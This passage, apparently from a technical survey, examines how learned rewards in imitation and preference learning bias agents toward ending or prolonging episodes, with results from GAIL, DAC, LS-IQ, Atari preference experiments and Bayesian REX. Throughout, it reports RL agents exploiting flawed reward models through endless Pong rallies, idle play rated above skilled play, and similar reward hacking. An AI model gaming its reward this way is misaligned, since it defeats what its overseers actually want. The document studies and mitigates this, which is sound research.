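| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant positive, no demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
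| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |
| Learned reward for the ending | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |

With the positive reward, the episodes always ran to the time limit. This is survival bias, and a thousand demonstrations made almost no difference to it. Agents given a constant negative reward solved the Empty task every time without any demonstrations.

Termination bias is easiest to see in tasks where the agent can end an episode without succeeding. In GoToDoor, the agent with a constant negative reward went to the nearest door, whatever its colour. The paper's text reports a 25% success rate for this agent, which is what chance would give with four doors, but the results table reports 38%. Agents given demonstrations as well as the negative reward did much better, so they clearly learned something from the discriminator. They still ended GoToDoor episodes sooner than agents with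 the neutral reward and succeeded slightly less often. Each percentage comes from only three training runs with 20 attempts each, so the gaps between the negative and neutral rewards are weak evidence.

### Learning a reward for the ending

To learn a reward for the absorbing state, Kostrikov and colleagues' method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), adds to each state's description a number that is 1 if the episode is over and 0 otherwise. Once the episode ends, DAC sets all the other numbers to zero. The discriminator's training data then includes absorbing states from both the expert and the agent, so it can learn whether being finished is typical of the expert. The return from the final step is now that step's reward plus the discounted sum of all the learned rewards after it.

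If the expert always finishes and the agent only loops, having ended the episode looks like expert behaviour and earns a high reward. If the expert stays upright while the agent keeps falling over, having ended the episode looks like agent behaviour and earns a low reward. The same formula can therefore suit both tasks the agent should finish and tasks it should keep going.

Orsini and colleagues ran the largest test of this repair, in a study that trained more than 500,000 agents. In five of their ten tasks, an episode ended early if a robot fell over or a robotic hand dropped a pen, so longer episodes tended to be better. The positive reward performed much better than the others on these tasks, but adding absorbing states eliminated its advantage. They concluded that its success had been "driven to a large extent by the reward bias" and not by imitation of the expert.

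DAC does less well when episodes can end in several ways. Its absorbing state is the same after a success as after a failure, so an agent that opens the wrong door collects the same later rewards as one that opens the right door. Only the rewards before the end can differ, and they may be small by comparison. In GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues' version of DAC succeeded 26% of the time, about what it would get by opening a door at random. However, their version learns only from fresh experience, while the original also reuses old experience, so the result may not apply exactly to the original.

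Dsouza points out in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* (2022) that the extra number is easy to add when the state is a short list of measurements but awkward when it is an image. Jena and colleagues note that some environments do not let the user change the state at all.

The problem also affects methods without a discriminator. IQ-Learn (2021) directly learns a Q-function, which estimates the return that will follow each action, and derives the reward from it. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) point out that IQ-Learn gives absorbing states a value of zero, so it can have the same biases. In their demonstration, an object had to reach an area in the middle of a square, and entering a forbidden zone, which the expert never did, ended the episode. IQ-Learn did not penalize entering the zone enough, and its agent did not consistently reach the middle.

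Their own method, LS-IQ, calculates the absorbing state's value instead of assuming it is zero. It pushes the reward towards a fixed target on the expert's steps and a lower one on the agent's. If those targets are 1 and −1 and γ is 0.99, the absorbing state has a value of 100 at the end of an expert's episode and −100 at the end of the agent's. With this method, the agent solved the task. Kostrikov and colleagues had tried a similar calculation with their learned rewards and found it much less stable than letting the algorithm estimate the value step by step.

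### Rewards that can take either sign

Jena and colleagues preferred to leave the environment unchanged and use the neutral reward. Their argument again assumes a perfect discriminator, so the agent gets a fixed reward for each expert action and an equal penalty for any other. A loop of one expert action and one other action adds up to zero, so the agent does better by finishing the task. Ending the episode early with a wrong action replaces a final reward with a final penalty, which also lowers the agent's total. In their grid worlds, the neutral reward did at least as well as every alternative.

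Early in training, however, the agent is easy to distinguish from an expert, so a real discriminator's output D is low for nearly all the agent's steps, and the neutral reward is almost as negative as log D. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained with AIRL commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. Whether they recover later depends on the task and the learning algorithm.

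*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) found failures of this kind on several standard robot tasks. It compared eight reward formulas on six tasks, scaling the scores so that an expert gets about 1. The neutral reward scored 1.11 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and 0.91 on Reacher, an arm that moves to a target. It scored about zero on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where a bad fall can end the episode. The negative reward had almost the same pattern, while the positive reward scored above 0.9 on all six tasks.

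Wang and Li suggest that survival bias may be less common than people think, but their tasks cannot settle the question. In Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, the robot needs to stay in the episode, so survival bias would raise its score. None of the six tasks resembles the one in which a robot arm had to finish quickly. The results do show that a reward that can take either sign isn't neutral in practice.

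The learning algorithm also mattered. On BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot has to cross rough ground, the neutral reward did poorly with PPO and very well with TD3. A reward with the right sign could also fail. One of the eight formulas, e raised to the power D, always gives a reward between 1 and 2.72, but it failed on Ant and scored only 0.24 on Walker2d. Wang and Li suspect that giving a reward of at least 1 for steps that look nothing like the expert's harms early learning.

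### What endings reveal about the task

If a constant reward can solve a task, a good score on that task is weak evidence that a method learns well from people. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) provides a set of small diagnostic tasks that test for such problems separately. Two of them test for bias toward ending or prolonging episodes. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps or move to a third state, which ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay as long as possible, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave as soon as possible.

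Given demonstrations from an optimal expert, two of three publicly available GAIL implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. So a reader who knows only that a project used GAIL can't tell which way its agents were biased.

An implementation of Christiano and colleagues' preference method had a different problem on the same tasks. It compared clips of equal length, and every step was worth the same, so every pair of clips tied. The comparisons therefore provided no training signal, and the reward function kept its random starting values throughout training. In some runs the agent happened to match the expert, and in others it did no better than chance. As in the corridor, the comparisons did not determine the reward's offset, so the network's random initialization set it.

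The imitation software library rejects variable-length episodes by default, and its documentation gives a broader reason for this. Whoever designs the rule that ends an episode knows the task, so an algorithm that is supposed to learn the task from people can get much of it from the rule. When only the sign of the reward remains to be learned, a method that happens to be biased toward the correct sign will look better than an unbiased one.

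On this view, DAC removes the advantage of having the right bias but does not solve the problem, because how an episode ends still reveals information about the task, and every algorithm can now exploit it equally well. The library's developers therefore recommend testing only with episodes of fixed length, as Christiano and colleagues did. The library rejects episodes of variable length for GAIL, AIRL and learning from preferences, but allows them for behavioural cloning, which learns from single steps and so cannot use the information.

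Users can switch the check off. According to the documentation, this may be reasonable if they want to study the bias itself, if they want to test that the software runs, or if the ending rule is trivial compared with the task. The rule would be trivial if, for example, the episode ends when a robot falls over but its task is to solve a Rubik's cube. In that case, the documentation's guidance is to disclose the leak prominently.

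Dsouza showed that the leak can also be enough to solve harder tasks. Dsouza trained the discriminator only on the agent's steps, without the expert's, and it gave every input the same negative reward. Agents trained with this reward still solved several grid worlds and three-dimensional mazes from images, while the ordinary method, which used demonstrations, failed. Dsouza thinks trying to match the expert interfered with the signal from episode endings.

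The trick stopped working in a grid with lava, where both success and failure ended the episode. Dsouza also tried several rewards that were constant from the start, but these worked less well than theory predicts, and the experiments do not show why. An agent therefore cannot always use a leak that exists in principle.

Fixing the length of episodes also causes problems. Dsouza notes that it's unclear what the agent should do in the steps left after it reaches its goal. Orsini and colleagues had a related problem with human demonstrations of opening a door and hammering a nail. The people stopped when they thought they had finished, but the agent always had 200 steps, so it may have been impossible to match their behaviour. Results were better when the discriminator was given only states, without actions, perhaps because the agent had to make the same movements at a different speed.

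### Does the bias persist?

Research from 2025 and 2026 still reports both biases. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual reward formulas on simulated robots and on Minatar, a set of simplified Atari games. On the robots, where every episode lasted 1,000 steps, the neutral reward did slightly better than the positive one. On Minatar, where episodes could end early, the neutral reward did poorly, as did a reward that is always negative. The paper explains that both gave mostly negative rewards, which encouraged agents to end the game. The researchers also tried fixing the length of the games, but this made performance much worse.

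Chirra and colleagues then used a language model to search for a better formula. It proposed 200 candidates, and the researchers trained agents with each one on Space Invaders and kept the formulas whose agents behaved most like the expert. The winning formula always gives a reward between 0 and 1. The researchers credit its success mainly to its shape, because it gives almost no reward for steps that look random, whereas the original GAIL reward still gives a noticeable amount. But like the GAIL reward, it can never penalize an extra step. In the three games they used, an episode ends when the player fails, so the tests would not reveal an agent that avoids finishing. An agent that matched the expert perfectly would get 0.25 per step from this formula, so it could presumably learn to delay finishing a maze.

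The bias can also change while the reward formula stays the same. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) trains simulated drivers with a reward based on AIRL. A weak discriminator assigns a lower probability to the agent's steps being fake than a strong one does, so it gives higher rewards and a stronger incentive to keep driving. Switching discriminators therefore also changes the agents' incentive to survive, and a researcher comparing two of them may mistake the effect of that incentive for a difference in quality. The paper corrects for this with an offset that adjusts to the discriminator's accuracy during training.

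Other projects choose the sign to suit the task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) studies robots that handle objects in tasks that end when the robot succeeds. It notes that positive learned rewards encourage such agents to "stay alive" and never complete the task, and it describes subtracting the largest possible reward so that every step is penalized. That should work well if success is the only way the episode can end. If dropping the object also ended the episode, the grid-world results suggest that the robot might learn to drop it.

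*RAPID* (2025), a system for high-speed drone flight, has to handle both flights that reach the goal and flights that end in a collision. It builds on LS-IQ and explicitly treats both outcomes as absorbing states. In *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026), the learned part of the reward can never be negative. It is meant to keep a humanoid robot's movements natural, and it comes from discriminators that compare those movements with recordings of people dodging. A preference for long episodes may do no harm here, because staying on its feet is part of the robot's job.

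The ending itself can still outweigh everything else in the reward. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert supervises a robot and stops it when it is about to go wrong, and the robot learns from these interventions. The researchers set the learned reward for interventions to zero and treated each stop as a true ending. The robot still learned to avoid being stopped, but this made its success rate on the task collapse. They fixed this by treating the stop as a cutoff instead, so that the algorithm's estimate of later rewards still counted.

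## Atari agents trained on a frozen model of human preferences

Christiano and colleagues hid the ends of games from their Atari agents so that the agents would learn only from human comparisons. This should also have removed the effect of any constant added to the reward at each step, which is one incentive to prolong play. But in one of their tests, agents playing Pong sometimes kept the ball in play indefinitely.

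### Learning the reward and the game together

The method runs three processes at once. In the first, the agent plays and adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward. The second picks pairs of clips from the agent's play and sends them to human raters. The third fits the reward model to the comparisons made so far. As the agent improves, the raters see clips of better play, and the reward model learns to score it.

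In the Atari experiments, which covered seven games, raters compared 5,500 pairs of clips while an agent played for 50 million steps. Each clip lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds, so the raters saw at most 275,000 steps, about 0.6% of the agent's experience. The raters, contractors who had played each game for five minutes beforehand, were told to pick the clip in which better things happened and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. The researchers also blacked out the on-screen score so that the reward model could not learn to read it.

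The games still restarted after the player lost, but for the agent, play was one continuous episode. In many experiments, a computer replaced the human rater and chose whichever clip earned more points. Many games take no points away for dying, so the researchers added a penalty when a game ended, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. Pong was the only game without this penalty. A game of Pong ends when either side reaches 21 points, so the ending can be a win.

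### Endless rallies in Pong

The method did well at Pong when comparisons arrived throughout training. About 3,300 computer-generated comparisons were enough to match, or come close to, an agent trained on the real score. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, before the agent had learned to play, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. Their rallies went on for an extremely long time and repeated the same sequence of events.

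The researchers attribute this to the reward model having captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player constantly misses the ball and almost never gets it past the opponent, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and few winning ones. A reward model fitted to them could learn to penalize misses without learning to reward winning shots.

If the model gives −1 for each lost point and 0 for everything else, an agent that wins 21–0 gets a total of 0, and so does an agent that rallies forever. Rallying may even be safer, because every point won leads to a new serve that the agent might miss, while a rally that repeats exactly carries no such risk.

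This explanation does not require the reward model to reward length, and the set-up makes it unlikely that it did. The clips were all equally long, and the computer that compared them counted only points, so it never favoured a rally for lasting longer. Because the agent saw no episode endings, a positive per-step offset would have added as much reward during a quick series of points as during a long rally. The model may still have given some reward for the sight of a ball in play, since Christiano and colleagues do not report its predictions during the rallies. But long rallies are weak evidence of a reward for length, because a reward for not losing would also produce them.

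### Frozen reward models in nine games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested reward models whose training data included competent play, unlike that of the Pong agents' reward model. They trained agents on nine games, using recordings of an expert player and up to 6,800 comparisons gathered throughout training. They then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

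The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model, although it had a finished reward model from the first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore a long way before finding any points. The training curves for these three games, each from a single run, show the predicted reward rising while the real score collapses.

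This is clearer evidence of reward hacking than the Pong rallies, because the new agents found behaviour that the reward model scored very highly and the game did not. The original runs, which used continuing feedback, had been successful. In Private Eye, their agents averaged about 52,000 points, compared with 42,500 for agents trained with a similar algorithm on the game's own score.

Ibarz and colleagues attributed the weakness partly to the timing of the predicted rewards. They compared predicted and true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, and the two usually agreed better over the longer stretches. A reward that arrives slightly early makes almost no difference to the total in ordinary play. However, if the model rewards an agent for approaching a treasure as well as for picking it up, the agent may be able to collect reward repeatedly by approaching and backing off. That would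 be the same kind of loop that Knox and Stone's agents got stuck in, although the paper's text does not describe what the new agents were doing. As in Pong, a per-step offset is an unlikely cause because the endings were hidden.

### How bad is it to die?

Ibarz and colleagues trained the frozen models on computer-generated comparisons. When they used human raters instead, the results were about as good in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

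In Montezuma's Revenge, the score does not go down when the character dies, but the human raters punished deaths anyway, which made the agent passive. This is the closest these experiments come to an agent that stays alive at the expense of its task. Mislabelling also contributed. The raters made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which barely mattered in most games but did damage in this one.

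In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. As a result, agents sometimes gained by missing the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit. One reward model for Pong led to endless rallies, while another sometimes made it worthwhile to cut a rally short. Both results follow from which events each model had learned to reward, and neither requires a reward for duration.

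The raters also tried to help the agent explore by preferring clips in which it seemed to be heading somewhere promising. But this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent got stuck repeating something useless. The expert recordings were a much more reliable way to help it explore.

In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, but the agents never learned to surface. Running out of air brought only a small penalty because game endings were hidden from the agents, and staying down gave them more time to shoot enemies. They averaged about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for agents trained on the real score. Part of the gap also arose because the comparisons didn't capture how much more rescuing divers is worth than shooting enemies.

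Hiding the endings therefore leaves open how much an agent should value survival. That now depends on the size of the penalty for dying, which comparisons convey poorly. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. The model can learn the difference only if other comparisons happen to link the two cases through rewards in between.

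### Why a finished reward model can fail a new agent

Oddly, a reward model can train one agent well and then train the next one badly. Ibarz and colleagues kept all their earlier comparisons, so the finished model's training data still covered weaker play. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) looked for causes of such failures in settings small enough to study closely.

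Their first experiment used HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner. The researchers trained each reward model on 2,000 computer-generated comparisons, but varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons, so that its total practice ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. At each setting they trained ten reward models, froze them, and trained five new agents on each. When the original agents practised longer, they performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

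The likely reason is that the comparisons included too little bad running. An agent that practises a lot between rounds soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running. With 8 million steps, the comparisons came overwhelmingly from high-reward behaviour, while with 1 million they covered the range from bad to good much more evenly. A new agent starts by flailing, so it needs a reward model that can tell slightly better flailing from slightly worse. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they found no such harm from extra practice in a small grid world. HalfCheetah episodes naturally have a fixed length, so the failure there did not come from making episodes longer or shorter.

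The second experiment shows a different failure. An agent in a 20 by 20 grid was rewarded for staying in one of two rooms joined by a narrow gap. The original agents spent most of their time in the correct room, so the comparisons contained little information about the other one. A single-network reward model sometimes gave its highest rewards to squares in the neglected room. The original agent could do well without ever reaching those squares. The researchers then calculated a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward, and such a policy goes straight to the squares with the highest predicted reward, wherever they are. Some of these new policies did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse and received almost no true reward.

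Averaging five networks solved the problem in this grid. Each network makes different errors about squares it has no data on, so the average has fewer extreme values. After averaging, every new policy did at least as well as the agent that had trained with its reward model. Ibarz and colleagues had used a single network, so averaging might have helped them too, but McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Atari failures have the same cause. Averaging is not a complete answer, because Christiano and colleagues averaged three networks in their Atari experiments and some of their Pong agents still rallied forever. If none of the comparisons show that winning a point is good, none of the networks will learn it.

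### Low error does not guarantee good behaviour

A reward model that fits its data well can still be a bad thing to optimize, and there are proofs of this. They use the word regret for the gap between the true return of the agent's policy and that of the best possible policy. (Knox and colleagues used it for single actions.)

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that if a reward model's expected error on the data distribution is low enough, a policy optimized for it will have low regret. But it also proves that for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which the regret can still be high. This can happen because the error is an average over the behaviour in the data, and optimization changes the behaviour.

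For example, suppose that one step in 10,000 in the data shows a useless glitch. The reward model gives the glitch 10 when its true reward is 0, and scores every other step correctly. The model's average error on the data is only 0.001. But if an agent learns to repeat the glitch at every step, the model's average error on the agent's steps is 10. Fluri and colleagues also showed that similar problems persist when training penalizes the agent for departing from a reference policy, a standard precaution with language models.

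Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) had already proved something similar in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, for a simpler problem in which the agent makes a single choice and the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. As comparisons accumulate, the standard method of fitting the weights converges on the true ones. But the proof measures error in a way that gives little importance to differences between options that raters seldom compared. For any number of comparisons, there are cases in which the true reward of the option the fitted reward ranks highest is, on average, at least 0.1 below that of the best option.

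Their remedy is pessimism, which means marking down options the data cover poorly. If the data cover the good options well enough, the shortfall then shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. In the two-room grid, a pessimistic agent would mark down high rewards in the room the original agent rarely visited.

Both results describe what can happen in the worst case and do not show how often it does. But the worst case matters more here than in ordinary statistics, because an agent that maximizes a reward is in effect searching for the errors that make the reward model overestimate reward the most.

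### Does continuing feedback solve the problem?

If the problem arises because the agent's behaviour moves away from the data, continuing to collect data should help. Christiano and colleagues concluded from the Pong rallies that feedback has to continue while the agent learns. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. When feedback continued, the score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, but only temporarily. Once an exploit takes up a noticeable share of the agent's play, it appears in the clips, the rater marks it down, and the reward model changes.

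This is good evidence that continuing feedback helps, but the frozen tests both used a new agent and stopped the feedback, so they do not show how much each change contributed. We also can't infer much about the final reward model from an agent that did well while the model was still changing. McKinney and colleagues argue that if the reward cannot train a new agent, the method has learned a policy and not really a reward function.

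In the Atari schedules, the rate of comparisons also fell as training went on, and after 50 million steps it was about one-eleventh of its initial level. The human raters for Ibarz and colleagues worked in batches about every six hours, and the agent played roughly 1.2 million steps between batches. Feedback was frequent enough for these games, but an agent that could do damage between batches would need closer supervision.

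Continuing to collect feedback does not correct the raters' biases. The passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge and the reward pits both arose while people were still comparing clips. More comparisons from people who dislike deaths will only teach the model more firmly that deaths are bad.

The agent can also keep useful clips from reaching the rater. Freire and colleagues describe how this could happen. If the agent reaches an excellent state it has never visited before, the reward model has no data on that state, so its prediction is more or less random, and probably lower than for the decent states it was trained on. The agent then learns to avoid the excellent state, and no one ever compares clips of it. When Freire and colleagues made the agent act at random 10% of the time while producing clips, results became more stable across their diagnostic tasks.

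More recent work pays closer attention to which behaviours are compared. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* learns a correction to a hand-written reward. In each round, it trains an agent on the current reward and collects comparisons between that agent's episodes and those of a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of human drivers. If the reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the worse episode's score over changing the better one's. This targets overrated behaviour, which an agent would exploit.

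The researchers tested the method with computer-generated comparisons on four tasks known for reward hacking. In one, the hand-written reward is the average speed of traffic, and automated cars learn to block a slip road so that the motorway stays fast. By the end of training, the repaired rewards matched or beat every alternative, including a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that learned a reward from scratch with continuing feedback. On three of the tasks, the competing methods were much less stable, and their performance could swing or decline as more comparisons came in. More feedback is apparently not enough if the comparisons don't cover the behaviour that matters.

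Unlike the Atari models, the repaired rewards could also reliably train new agents. Longer training did no harm in the traffic task or in one about pandemic restrictions, but it eventually made results worse in a task about insulin doses for a simulated diabetic patient. Even a repaired reward may be safe only for about as much optimization as it went through during the repair.

For language models, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, give part of the rater's job to another language model. It periodically reads the output of the model in training and drafts penalties for flaws that the reward model seems to encourage, and a judge then applies these penalties to every response. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually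 worsened results on outside tests. Adding the penalties allowed longer training and gave better results. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the flaws they had found, which suggests that a single round of repairs would not have been enough.

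## The idle player that a learned Atari reward rated above real players

The endless Pong rallies did not show whether the reward model rewarded duration, because a reward for not losing points could also have produced them. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They learned rewards for five Atari games from ranked recordings of play, then checked how those rewards rated a player that did nothing. In Beam Rider, a space shooter, the idle player scored no points, but its predicted return was 1.8 times that of a player averaging 2,587 points.

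### Learning a reward from ranked games

Their method, Bayesian REX, builds on T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). T-REX starts with a few recordings of play, ranked from worst to best. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward function whose totals put the recordings in that order, then trains an agent on that reward function. The recordings can all be poor, because the aim is to learn what makes some better than others. In the main Atari tests, the 12 recordings for each game came from successive stages of an agent learning to play and were ranked by their true scores. The agents trained with T-REX beat the best recording in seven of eight games.

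For every game except Enduro, a car race, T-REX compared clips instead of whole games. It drew 6,000 pairs, each with one clip from a better game and one from a worse game. Both clips in a pair had the same length, between 50 and 100 observations, so a constant added to the reward at every step would cancel out. The clip from the better game always started at the same point as the other clip or later. This rule avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the start of a good one, and it encourages rewards that rise as the player makes progress. But it also means that a reward equal to the number of steps played so far would never score the clip from the worse game higher.

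T-REX then passes each reward through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The agent therefore receives a positive reward at every step, even when the network's output is negative.

So using clips of equal length did not remove the incentive to last longer. In Pong, Brown and colleagues found that T-REX ended up favoring longer games without a clear win or loss. In Enduro, agents trained on clips scored no points, so the researchers compared whole games with some frames left out, which meant a game's length could affect the comparison directly.

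### How whole games can teach a reward for lasting

Many different reward functions can explain 12 ranked games, but T-REX returns only one. Bayesian REX draws a large sample of them. It first trains a network to turn the last four frames of a game into 64 numbers, called features. Each candidate reward function scores a step with a different weighted sum of these features. The sampler starts with random weights and repeatedly proposes small changes. It accepts any change that fits the rankings better and some that fit them worse, so over time it visits more probable weights more often. It adds up each game's features only once and reuses the totals, so it can test 100,000 candidates in about five minutes on a laptop.

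Those totals cover whole games, which differ in length. Brown and colleagues tested the learned rewards on four players, A to D, which were snapshots of an agent at successive stages of training on the true score. In Beam Rider, their games averaged 1,373, 1,413, 2,390 and 2,965 steps, in the same order as their scores. A constant reward of 0.01 per step would give them totals of 13.7, 14.1, 23.9 and 29.7. With those totals, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of nearly 1 that D ranks above A. If the 12 recordings follow the same pattern, their ranking gives little reason to prefer a reward for shooting enemies over one for staying alive.

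Unlike in the corridor example, the comparisons here do affect the per-step offset, and they push it upwards.

One of the sampler's rules may push it the same way. The sampler rejects any weights that give the worst recording a negative total, which excludes every reward that averages below zero per step in that game. Brown and colleagues describe this as a simple shift in the range of returns that doesn't affect how well the weights explain the rankings. That would be true of a constant added to each game's total, but a constant added to each step changes the totals of long games more than those of short ones.

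But the effect also occurs without the rule. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) described an earlier version of the method that treated all weights as equally likely before using the rankings. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, this version predicted a return of 6,256 for an idle player and 21.5 for player D.

### Idle players in five games

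Game length correlated closely with true score among the test players, so Brown and colleagues suspected that the learned reward favored longer games. They built the idle player to test this. In Breakout, it never releases the ball. In Beam Rider, no new enemies appear after the ship is hit until the player moves, so the idle ship can stay there until the emulator stops at 99,994 steps.

The table compares the idle player with player D. The pessimistic return is a low-end estimate that allows for uncertainty about the reward. The last column is the predicted return divided by the number of steps.

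| Game | Player | True score | Steps | Predicted return | Pessimistic return | Predicted reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | D | 2,586.7 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 | 0.019 |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0.001 |
| Breakout | D | 41.2 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 0.014 |
| Breakout | Idle | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0.006 |
| Seaquest | D | 887.6 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 0.025 |
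| Seaquest | Idle | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0.025 |
| Enduro | D | 199.8 | 3,888 | 526.2 | 192.9 | 0.135 |
| Enduro | Idle | 0 | 3,322 | 245.9 | −31.7 | 0.074 |
| Space Invaders | D | 598.2 | 848 | 150.5 | 63.8 | 0.177 |
| Space Invaders | Idle | 0 | 504 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 0.037 |

In Beam Rider, a step of D's play earned about 19 times as much learned reward as an idle step, but the idle game lasted about 34 times as long, so it earned more in total. The problem was worse in Seaquest, the submarine game, where an idle step earned as much as a step of D's play and about as much as a step by players A, B or C. The total learned reward for these players therefore depended almost entirely on how many steps they played.

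In Enduro and Space Invaders, where idling did not prolong the game, the idle player's predicted return was below those of all four test players. The idle car lost its race in about the time player A took, and alien lasers soon hit the idle gunner.

Another Space Invaders test separated length from quality. One of the researchers played in several odd ways. In one recording, the player hid behind a barrier without shooting, scored nothing and lasted 938 steps. In another, the player shot only at the second and fourth columns of aliens, scored 315 and lasted 728 steps. The learned reward was 83.0 for hiding and 56.2 for shooting. When Brown and colleagues counted only the first 600 steps of each recording, shooting correctly ranked higher, but only slightly, with 34.6 against 32.4 for hiding.

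### Short clips leave the sign to chance

The paper's appendix also compares Bayesian REX with two other ways of estimating uncertainty. One is an ensemble of five T-REX networks trained on clips. The other is a single network, trained on whole games, that produces a range of predictions through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

The dropout network greatly overrated idling in two games. In Seaquest, it gave the idle player 16,211 and player D 280. In Breakout, where the idle player now ran for 99,994 steps, it gave the idle player 6,051 and player D 56. The ensemble trained on clips instead rated the idle player below player A. With player A set at zero, the idle player got about −19,800 in Seaquest and −39,300 in Breakout.

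Clips did not solve the problem, because the ensemble also gave low ratings to good players who lasted a long time. In Breakout, an agent that scored 389 over 13,762 steps got −5,390. Both this agent and the idle player lost about 0.4 for every step they played beyond player A's 203, which is what a negative per-step offset would produce. In Seaquest, players B, C and D scored more than twice as much as A and lasted twice as long, but the ensemble rated all three below A.

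In these two games, the offset seems to be negative by chance. An agent trained on such a reward without the sigmoid might try to end the game early. The two models differ in more than their training clips, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Fixed-length clips are still in use. *SP3O*, from August 2026, analyses how long they should be when the rater can watch only a limited amount of footage. Short clips make the result depend more on the rater's guess about what happens afterwards, while long ones leave fewer comparisons and noisier estimates. With either, the rater cannot indicate that an episode should have ended sooner.

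### The pessimistic return as a warning sign

Each reward function that Bayesian REX samples gives a player a return. The predicted return in the table is the mean of these returns, and the pessimistic return is their 5th percentile, so 95% of the sampled functions give the player at least that much. A player with a high mean and a very low 5th percentile does well under most of the sampled functions and terribly under a few.

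In Beam Rider, the pessimistic return clearly identified the idle player. It was −1,557.1 for that player and between 7.9 and 31.5 for the four test players. Brown and colleagues suggest that such figures could help detect reward hacking.

But the warning partly reflects the game's length. Spread over 99,994 steps, −1,557.1 is only about −0.016 per step. Small differences in the value that the sampled rewards assign to an idle step add up to a huge difference in the total. The same can happen with a good player who survives for a long time.

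That seems to be part of what happened in Breakout. Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the most probable of the sampled rewards, and the agent scored 401 over 8,780 steps. Its pessimistic return was −370.2, while the idle player's was 1.0, slightly above the 0.5 of player A, the weakest test player. Anyone who screened players by pessimistic return would have rejected the best player and kept the idle one. Brown and colleagues think the agent looked risky because the best recording had scored only 32. None of the recordings showed a player hitting the top layers of bricks, so rewards that valued only the lower layers still fit the ranking.

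In Seaquest, the check failed to catch the idle player. The idle player's pessimistic return was 842.5, about 33 times player D's, because nearly all the sampled rewards had the same error. The 5th percentile can reveal an error only if some of the sampled rewards don't have it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds depend on good features, thorough sampling and accurate rankings.

Two later papers use this kind of uncertainty to choose the policy, instead of only checking it afterwards. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) balances a policy's expected return against its average return under the worst few percent of sampled rewards. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) trains policies with a similar objective. Such a policy can stay close to the demonstrator's behavior where the reward is uncertain, and depart from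 it where the reward is high with little uncertainty. It is unclear whether this would have helped in Seaquest, where the learned reward for idling was high with little uncertainty.

### Repair by ranking two more games

Brown and colleagues then added two games to the 12 Breakout recordings and ran the sampler again. One was played by the agent that had scored 401, and they ranked it above all the others. The other was an idle game, which they ranked last. The idle player's predicted return fell from 41.2 to −5.0. The good agent's predicted return rose from 98.2 to 606.8, and its pessimistic return rose from −370.2 to 289.1. In Seaquest, adding a single 3,000-step recording of idling lowered the idle player's predicted return from 2,471.6 to −321.7.

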